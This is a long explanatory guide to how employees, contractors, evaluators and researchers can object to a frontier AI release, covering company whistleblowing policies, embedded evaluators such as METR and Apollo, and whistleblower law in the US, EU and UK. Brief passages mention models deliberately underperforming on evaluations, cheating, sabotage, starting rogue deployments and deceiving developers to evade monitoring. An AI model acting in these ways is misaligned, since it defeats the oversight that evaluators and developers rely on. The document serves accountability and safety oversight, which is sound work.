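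OpenAI still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. An employee who published the test results because Compliance had ignored them would therefore be taking a serious risk. OpenAI's appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as when the company or an authority fails to act in time or the danger is imminent.

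### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative found

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's earlier three-page policy with outside whistleblowing specialists and made 13 recommendations. In January 2026 it judged that the new 13-page version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. The improvements included the separate category for AI safety concerns and the central role of Compliance. The role of Compliance reduced AIWI's worry about the legal department, whose lawyers have to act in the company's interest, which may differ from that of the person reporting a concern.

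Besides the lack of an appeal, AIWI found no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. The engineer could write to a committee member, but OpenAI doesn't say the member would have to do anything. AIWI also couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from executives, or whether an employee could enforce the promise against retaliation where no statute already applies. OpenAI's promise not to reveal a reporter's identity without consent appears only in the EU appendix. AIWI also found that the policy leaves out some SB 53 requirements, such as monthly progress updates to the person who reported.

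OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received AIWI's findings, so the eight improvements are not evidence of AIWI's influence. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and based it only on the written policy. It acknowledged that OpenAI might do more in practice than the policy says, and planned to ask the company about this before publishing a full evaluation. Unwritten good practice is of limited use to an employee deciding whether to report, because nobody can hold the company to it.

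AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern internally. That seems excessive for a question about how many trials a percentage is based on, at least while the discussion is friendly. It makes more sense once the engineer is about to allege that the company broke its own framework.

### Other companies, and how often anyone uses these channels

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose that they have internal policies but have not published them in full, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a table comparing how open the developers are. In June 2026, the table still listed Anthropic's policy as unpublished, six months after AIWI reported that Anthropic had published it. AIWI may count a policy as published only if it covers more than the RSP, or the table may be out of date, in which case its entries for the other companies could be too.

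Employees of those three companies can presumably read their employer's policies, but outsiders can't check whether a technical objection would reach anyone qualified to judge it. There is little outside evidence about Google, but AIWI cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that put Google among the bottom three.

None of the companies AIWI compared publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them. AIWI mentions that Anthropic informally shared some information about use of its channel during a review of the RSP with the outside evaluator METR, but this is not regular reporting. By contrast, in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

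Without published figures on these reports, nobody outside the company can tell whether an objection sent to Compliance or the Responsible Scaling Officer has ever delayed a release. The total number of reports would not be enough, since a low number could mean that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust the channel. It would be more useful to know how many reports concerned a pending release, and how many of those changed the decision before launch.

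AIWI's interviews suggest that distrust is part of the explanation. Many current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers did not know of their company's system or did not understand it. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it. Another said managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. The interviews don't show how common this fear is, because AIWI doesn't say how many people these findings are based on, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be more worried than their colleagues.

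Figures from American securities law give a rough idea of the risk of retaliation for objecting internally. About three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to raise the matter inside their company, but people who first reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. If internal reporting added no risk, one would expect a share nearer 75%. The gap is only suggestive, because the two figures describe different groups of people and most of the cases are about money rather than engineering. It also has an obvious explanation, since a company can't punish someone for a report to a regulator that it doesn't know about.

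### Objecting without the formal channels

In 2026, employees applied much of their pressure outside these procedures. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) described employees of several AI companies organising through office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some urging top executives to pause development. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported fears among staff at both about models the companies had not yet released.

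Having many signatories helps when employees want the company to change direction. It matters less for the objection to the 1% claim, because the number of signatories doesn't affect whether that objection is right. Signing as a group can still protect a technical objector, since it is harder to single out one of twenty signatories.

Talking to outside experts is riskier. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The only outside disclosures it expressly protects are those to government bodies, which do not include evaluators such as METR. By October 2026, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Its security staff had found disappearing Signal messages between some of them and an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal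 chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

In a statement carried by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI maintained that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Either way, an employee who wants to discuss a disputed test with an outside evaluator would be wise to get written permission first, even if their job already involves talking to that evaluator.

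Evaluators who work inside the companies could become a safer route for objections. METR employees now have access to Anthropic's offices and systems, and Anthropic has told staff to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. An engineer there could probably show them the results of 100 attacks on a filter. OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI must be involved before assessors from Apollo Research have any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them, unless it has pre-approved that employee. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an engineer still can't use this route to tell Apollo about a flawed test without the company knowing.

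## How contractors, evaluators and independent researchers can object

Someone outside the company may be the first to doubt the invented 1% claim. That person may be a contractor who wrote the ten templates behind the 100 attacks, an outside evaluator who ran the attacks, or a researcher who reads about them in the system card after the launch. None of them is guaranteed a place at the approval meeting on 16 March. Their contracts and the company's rules mostly determine what they can see and say.

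### Contractors

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns applies to its "extended workforce" and to anyone else who provides services to it, so a contractor can report to the same Compliance team and anonymous hotline as an employee. But in a footnote, OpenAI tells these workers to go to their primary employer first if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. The employer then passes on whatever it thinks appropriate.

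The footnote is in the section on misconduct, and OpenAI gives no such instruction for AI safety concerns. A contractor who thinks that ten templates can't support the 1% claim can therefore go straight to OpenAI, and would be wise to label the message an AI safety concern. A staffing agency probably employs nobody who can judge the statistics, and it has an interest in keeping OpenAI as a client. Waiting for the agency to forward the objection could easily take up the eleven days before the meeting.

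OpenAI promises in its policy not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. This promise protects contractors less, because their employer is a different company with its own rules. If that company stops offering a contractor work on OpenAI projects, it may be hard to show who decided that, or why. In the European Union, OpenAI extends the policy's protections to contractors, subcontractors and suppliers where whistleblower law requires it.

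Anthropic wrote its reporting policy for employees and board members, though it encourages contractors to report too. AIWI thought the policy also seemed to cover research partners and evaluation organisations. A contractor would still have to allege a breach of the RSP, probably without having read the full Risk Report.

### Evaluators who test a model before release

Outside evaluators have tested many frontier models with the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. These evaluations measure what a model can do without a person directing each step.

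Test scores can't be trusted on their own, since a model might underperform on purpose. Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

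A checklist like this makes part of the evaluation depend on the company answering truthfully. METR (2025) also asked Anthropic to complete one when it reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against the people using it. The questions covered assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on. METR could not publish the answers, so readers of the review had to trust METR's judgement of evidence they couldn't see.

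An evaluator who disagrees with the company has a good route through the draft Risk Report. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment on the draft, and any comments available go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they decide. When the two executives report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic commits them to sharing the internal feedback but does not mention the external feedback. An evaluator who wants the directors to read a disagreement should therefore ask in writing for it to be shared with them.

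OpenAI says outside assessments are additional evidence that helps inform its deployment decisions. An evaluator could also try the formal channel for AI safety concerns, whose policy covers anyone "providing services" to OpenAI. It is unclear whether that includes METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations.

The company writes the system card and may misstate an outside evaluator's results in it. Suppose the evaluator reports no successes in 100 related attacks, and the company turns this into "a failure rate under 1%". That inference is wrong, but readers may think the evaluator endorsed it. METR publishes its own reports, so it could correct such a mistake in public. An evaluator that can't do this should get the company to agree, before testing starts, to show it the relevant passage of the card in time to object.

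Testing just before release also misses some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before launch, and that much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. These arguments support giving evaluators access during development, though Apollo has an interest in making them because it offers that service.

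### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

An external reviewer of a Risk Report examines the company's argument but might not run any tests. Anthropic asks the reviewer to say publicly whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and what would reduce the risk. The reviewer also assesses the redactions, including whether a redacted passage matters to any disagreement, and can thus warn the public that missing text is important without revealing it.

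Reviewers can see a lot of internal material. When METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report's section on the automation of research, it had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers are also free to publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

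The timing is much less helpful to anyone trying to stop a release. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. They can get it a week later than the board and the Trust, so a review could be on time and still appear 37 days after the directors got the report. On 12 March, METR (2026) published its review of the 11 February version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but it does not yet require this.

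Anthropic expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions, but the RSP doesn't commit it to responding to their conclusions. A reviewer could publish a serious disagreement and receive no reply. The company says it wants these reviews to carry weight with the public and its own staff, and the reviewer has to rely on the pressure this creates.

### What came of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access". Negotiations were difficult. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

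Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. Anthropic is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and much wider access.

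OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. Apollo Research set out its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Further details come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

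| Evaluator and company | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment by six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
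| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls; six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to and can limit the evidence they publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
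| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

METR's position at Anthropic is fairly close to what Amodei promised, but SecureBio's is far from it. SecureBio's need for approval also seems to conflict with the RSP's terms for a full external review, which let reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. SecureBio's work may still be useful, but Anthropic shouldn't count it as such a review unless it changes SecureBio's terms. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

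OpenAI has not given its evaluators employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for its choice of partners and for acting voluntarily, but concluded that the arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. An evaluator who reads only finished documents may never learn that an engineer disputed the 100 attacks in a chat before the launch review.

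OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also has a process for giving evaluators a statement about something they learned informally. That could help an evaluator who hears about the disputed attacks in conversation and needs something to cite, although the statement would come from OpenAI.

Publication rules can also weaken an objection. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before evaluators publish them. This is sensible when an evaluator has found a way past a filter that attackers could use, but less so when the finding is that 100 related attacks don't support a 1% claim, because attackers would learn very little from it. Evaluators would benefit from negotiating a shorter delay for errors in the company's reasoning, since the launch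 may otherwise happen before they can publish.

### Can evaluators be independent?

Evaluators depend on the companies they assess for access, and sometimes for money. The financial dependence is easier to fix. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and, according to its donor page, can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It doesn't seem short of other funding, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

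METR accepts free use of the companies' models. Like any outside evaluator, it needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before launch, and a developer that disliked its last report could refuse. The three evaluations on METR's list that it did without the developer's involvement all covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, which lets anyone test the models after release.

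The consulting firm Accenture has a different conflict. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size could probably meet them. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have any other significant business with the company. That is the better test here, because a firm can want to keep a valuable partner happy without depending on it.

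For external reviews of Risk Reports, Anthropic rules out organisations with a financial interest in the company and reviewers with close personal relationships there. It also wants to avoid teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. This is a weak standard, because a team that depends mostly on these companies would still meet it. The Trust's power to approve the reviewer is probably a stronger protection, although Anthropic proposes the candidates.

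Some evidence suggests that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings and keep its access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR assessment of AI agents used inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning copies running without authorisation, though not very robust ones. METR said it had more editorial independence than in earlier projects. Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR further access later that year.

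This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the report included no request for any company to stop a launch. By the autumn, both companies also needed credible outsiders after the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. Stronger evidence would be a company renewing an evaluator's access after the evaluator had publicly opposed one of its releases.

Even a willing company can leave evaluators with too little time. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones reported that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. They disclosed this, which helps readers decide how far to trust the findings.

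Apollo negotiated a general right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, so if OpenAI withheld the attack logs, Apollo could say that it hadn't seen them. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Outsiders can't easily check which reason applied, but they can see what was missing from the evaluation and give its conclusions less weight accordingly.

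Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. If the researchers' former colleagues believe it anyway, they will tell evaluators less, whatever access the evaluators have by contract.

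These remedies make it harder for a company to hide a disagreement with an evaluator once it has given that evaluator access, but the company can still choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. To prevent that, someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluator and guarantee its access.

### Independent researchers

An independent researcher needs nobody's approval to publish, but usually starts with much less evidence. The normal first step is to report a flaw in the released model. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes. Anthropic asks people who report security flaws to include the steps and evidence needed to reproduce the flaw, along with any plans to publish.

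Anthropic takes reports through several channels, so a researcher has to find the right one. It runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, through the platform HackerOne. Its rules there separate ordinary security flaws from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and Anthropic asks for jailbreak reports at a different email address. On its page of voluntary commitments, it gives users another address for safety issues and mentions bounties for flaws in its classifiers. Someone who gets past a biology filter would do best to check the classifier bounty first, since it covers that kind of flaw and may pay.

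Testing a company's safeguards can look like an attack, so researchers want a safe harbour, a promise that the company won't take legal action against those who follow its rules. Anthropic's policy is generally to presume good faith if researchers test only to find and report vulnerabilities and avoid causing harm. But Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" over who qualifies. The policy is also about vulnerabilities in its information systems, so a researcher who tests the model's safeguards by asking for pathogen instructions can't be sure that it applies.

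*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, proposed a broader system. It called for standard flaw reports, with rules of engagement for researchers, so that companies could reproduce and sort reports more easily. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering many kinds of flaw and offer a legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone it might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. Under this system, the researcher with the pathogen prompts would know what was allowed, and other developers could check their own filters.

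Reporting a flaw is different from objecting to a release. Suppose a researcher reports one prompt that gets past the invented company's filter, and the company blocks the prompt and closes the case. That one prompt doesn't disprove the company's claim that the filter fails in under 1% of attacks, because a filter that fails in 0.5% of attacks would also let some through.

To turn this into an objection, the researcher has to quote the 1% claim from the system card and give evidence against it. If the researcher writes 100 new attacks independently of one another and five succeed, that is strong evidence, because with a true failure rate of 1%, five or more would succeed only about 0.3% of the time. The company could reply that these attacks were unusually skilful, so the researcher should describe how they compare with those in the card. The researcher also has to explain why the release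 depended on the claim and ask for something the company can still do, such as restricting biology questions until it has repeated its tests.

Account bans could prevent outside researchers from measuring how often a company's safeguards fail, though they could still report individual failures. If the company bans people after five attempts to bypass a safeguard, a researcher can't make 100 without opening new accounts, which may break the rules that a safe harbour depends on. A company that wants outsiders to check its safeguards therefore has to exempt approved researchers from its bans.

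The people who handle flaw reports may be able to fix a filter but have no authority over the release. The researcher should ask them to forward the objection to whoever approved it, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. The companies' procedures for raising concerns are meant for people who work for or with them, so an independent researcher can't count on getting a decision. If the company doesn't answer, the researcher can publish the counts and a general description of the method, without the prompts that worked.

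## Where to file with a government, and what protects the person who files

If OpenAI-style Compliance reviewers close the concern about the 1% claim without changing anything, or haven't answered by 12 March, the engineer could go to a government. Whether the law protects the engineer depends on where they work, what their job is, and whether they are reporting a breach of the law or only a danger. No filing described here automatically postpones the 20 March release.

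### California: staff who deal with catastrophic risk

The invented company is in California, has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and had revenue of more than $500 million last year. That makes it a "large frontier developer" under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and it has to follow all the rules in that law.

The law gives most protection to a covered employee, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who tests a biology filter almost certainly qualifies, but other cases are less clear. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, points out that theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would include only the safety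 staff who deal with catastrophic risk, and a court may have to decide which reading applies.

A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

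To report a danger, the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that people could get past the filter, obtain expert-level help with a biological weapon, and hurt more than 50 people. The engineer wouldn't need proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy overstated the standard in telling the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to meet it. But LawAI also worries that people who can't calculate such a risk will keep quiet.

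The engineer's objection works better as a report of a breach. SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time of launch. If the company publishes the 1% figure after reading the engineer's calculation, it will have trouble arguing that the statement was reasonable. Until it publishes the figure, the number exists only in an internal report, and it is less clear that the company has made a statement the engineer can challenge.

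A large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes under SB 53, so the engineer could report that testers skipped a test the framework requires. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, so if the engineer bases an objection only on the Preparedness Framework, they might not be alleging a breach of SB 53.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, found it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because the statute lists federal authorities separately and requires the same Attorney General to report to the state legislature each year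 from 2027. Luskin and LawAI also doubt, with better reason, whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", so it is safer for anyone who wants to tell Congress to report to the Attorney General first. The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline that refers callers to the responsible agency.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in them. These rules make it harder to suppress a report, but monthly updates are too slow for this release.

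LawAI also found that SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous channel in good faith but requires reasonable cause for protection against retaliation. Someone who is sincere but has weak evidence could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them. The law does not explicitly bar the company from trying to identify them.

If the company fires the engineer for reporting, the engineer can sue. The engineer has to show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company then has to prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and has to consider whether refusing one would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

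The court can also make the company pay the engineer's legal fees. Luskin criticises SB 53 for not specifying back pay or damages, though LawAI expects a successful employee to get damages under the wider Labor Code. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a large developer, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules.

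Reports by covered employees are exempt from California's public records law. But the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, and LawAI found no rule guaranteeing the employee's confidentiality.

### California: other employees, contractors and the public

Critics disagree about how much protection other employees have. Under SB 53, covered employees can report a danger before it has hurt anyone. The Public Press published a table in which the law offers no protection before harm occurs, but this seems to confuse the rule on what employees can report with the definition of a covered employee. That definition refers to "critical safety incidents," most of which involve harm that has already happened.

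The Public Press is right that SB 53 doesn't protect other staff who report a danger that breaks no law. But LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) explained before SB 53 passed that section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protected any employee who reported a violation of federal, state or local law, either internally or to a government agency. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees it doesn't cover.

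SB 53 also created new duties, which gave these employees more breaches to report. For example, a colleague in marketing could report a system card with a misleading 1% failure rate. If the card gave an honest rate of 5%, the colleague might be more alarmed but would probably have no breach to report.

Contractors have neither protection. Early drafts of the bill included them, along with board members and corporate officers, but amendments in early September 2025 limited the definition to employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that the sponsors had taken the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Those worries are a good reason to limit public disclosure, but a weaker reason to leave contractors unprotected when they report to the Attorney General, who must already consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

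SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or commissioned evaluators. The exclusion of contractors matters for the 1% claim, because the contractor who wrote the ten templates may know better than anyone that the 100 attacks weren't independent. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really employees.

Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for confidential reports. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

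This route won't help much before a release, because an incident usually requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The independent researcher who got five of 100 attacks past the filter has found a weakness that doesn't count as an incident.

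### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Public Press, it leaves whistleblower protection to existing state law, which covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI considers that state law broader than California's because it covers contractors and significant harm to even one person. The contractor who wrote the templates would therefore be much better protected in New York.

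Section 740 of New York's Labor Law normally protects a worker who reports to a public body only if they first made a good-faith effort to notify their employer. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public and a reasonable belief that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. An engineer in New York is therefore safer sending the objection to a manager before filing with the state, and keeping proof of when they sent it.

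Illinois also has a frontier-model law, SB 315, and an employee there could report a breach of it under the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since 2025 that Act has also protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois therefore seems to be a second exception to the pattern Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which state laws other than New York's mostly cover only legal violations.

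### Federal routes

No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI safety. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model could break into Hugging Face and warned a government body. It is unclear whether that employee would have had any protection, because federal laws for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. In California, a covered employee could have relied on SB 53, but only if they had reasonable cause to fear either harm that met the law's definition of catastrophic or a violation of the law.

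The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if they can't identify a broken law. Employers couldn't use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep a dispute out of court. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), whistleblowers would have six years to file claims and would receive no financial rewards. Legal 500 and Luskin read the bill as covering contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues treat the inclusion of contractors as an improvement in a later version.

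The bill was still pending in early November 2026. Grassley had tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain. If neither measure passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

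Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, could change what employees can report. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, so employees in California would still have some protection, but how much would depend on what the new federal rules required. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors proposed in November that more protective state laws remain in force.

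The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is a suitable place to file if the company may have misled investors. The company can be private, because the rules against fraud also apply when private companies sell shares. An internal report with a weak statistical claim wouldn't normally be enough. The engineer would have a stronger case if the company had told investors that its filter fails in under 1% of attacks, and the claim was important enough to affect their decision to invest. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer and pays awards in some successful cases.

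Members of Congress can hold hearings and question executives in public, but an individual member can't order a company to delay a launch. So Congress is better suited to dealing with a pattern of unsafe releases or a gap in the law than with a meeting on 16 March. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises of AI oversight from the Democrats who will chair committees from January. Their interest may get an objector a hearing, but it doesn't protect the objector's job.

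### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted whistleblower channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The engineer could argue that a test using 100 attacks from ten templates does not meet these requirements.

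Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former workers and job applicants. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and can go to an authority without reporting internally first. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove it had another reason. The directive also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers the lack of such protection in SB 53 a serious weakness, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

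An engineer in San Francisco could write to the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, but the directive probably wouldn't protect them if their company fired them in California, because it works through the national laws of EU countries. Section 1102.5 wouldn't protect them either, because it covers breaches of American law. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, not retaliating against people who take such concerns to the authorities is a sign of a healthy risk culture, but a worker would struggle to enforce that in court. An engineer in California would do better to report a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General first.

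Under Article 89 of the AI Act, a company that builds a product on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act. The complaint must give the developer's contact point, the facts, the provisions concerned, and why the company believes the developer breached them. A software firm that relied on the 1% claim when it built the model into its product could file one. But Article 89 doesn't protect the firm if the developer responds by offering it worse terms.

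An independent researcher has no right to complain under Article 89, but can take evidence to a member of the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send the office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and the relevant facts. The researcher whose five attacks succeeded could supply these, but can't make the panel act on them.

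### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law specifically on frontier models, so objectors depend on general employment law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including agency staff and some contractors, who report a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The worker must reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of lives, and a contract can't take away the right to report it.

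If the harm hasn't happened yet, the worker must reasonably believe that it is "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal has interpreted as more probable than not. That standard is hard to meet for someone warning of a small chance of a catastrophe. It would be easier to argue that the company is breaching a legal obligation, if the worker can find one that applies.

The engineer can report to the employer, or to a regulator on an official list if the matter is within that regulator's remit. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner, but no regulator on it has general responsibility for decisions to release AI models. The engineer could therefore report a flaw in how the company handles personal data to the Information Commissioner, but there is no obvious regulator to tell about a flaw in the biology filter.

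The table compares protection against retaliation for people who report to a government. It leaves out specialised laws such as those on securities.

| Place | Employee reporting a breach of AI law | Employee reporting a danger that breaks no law | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
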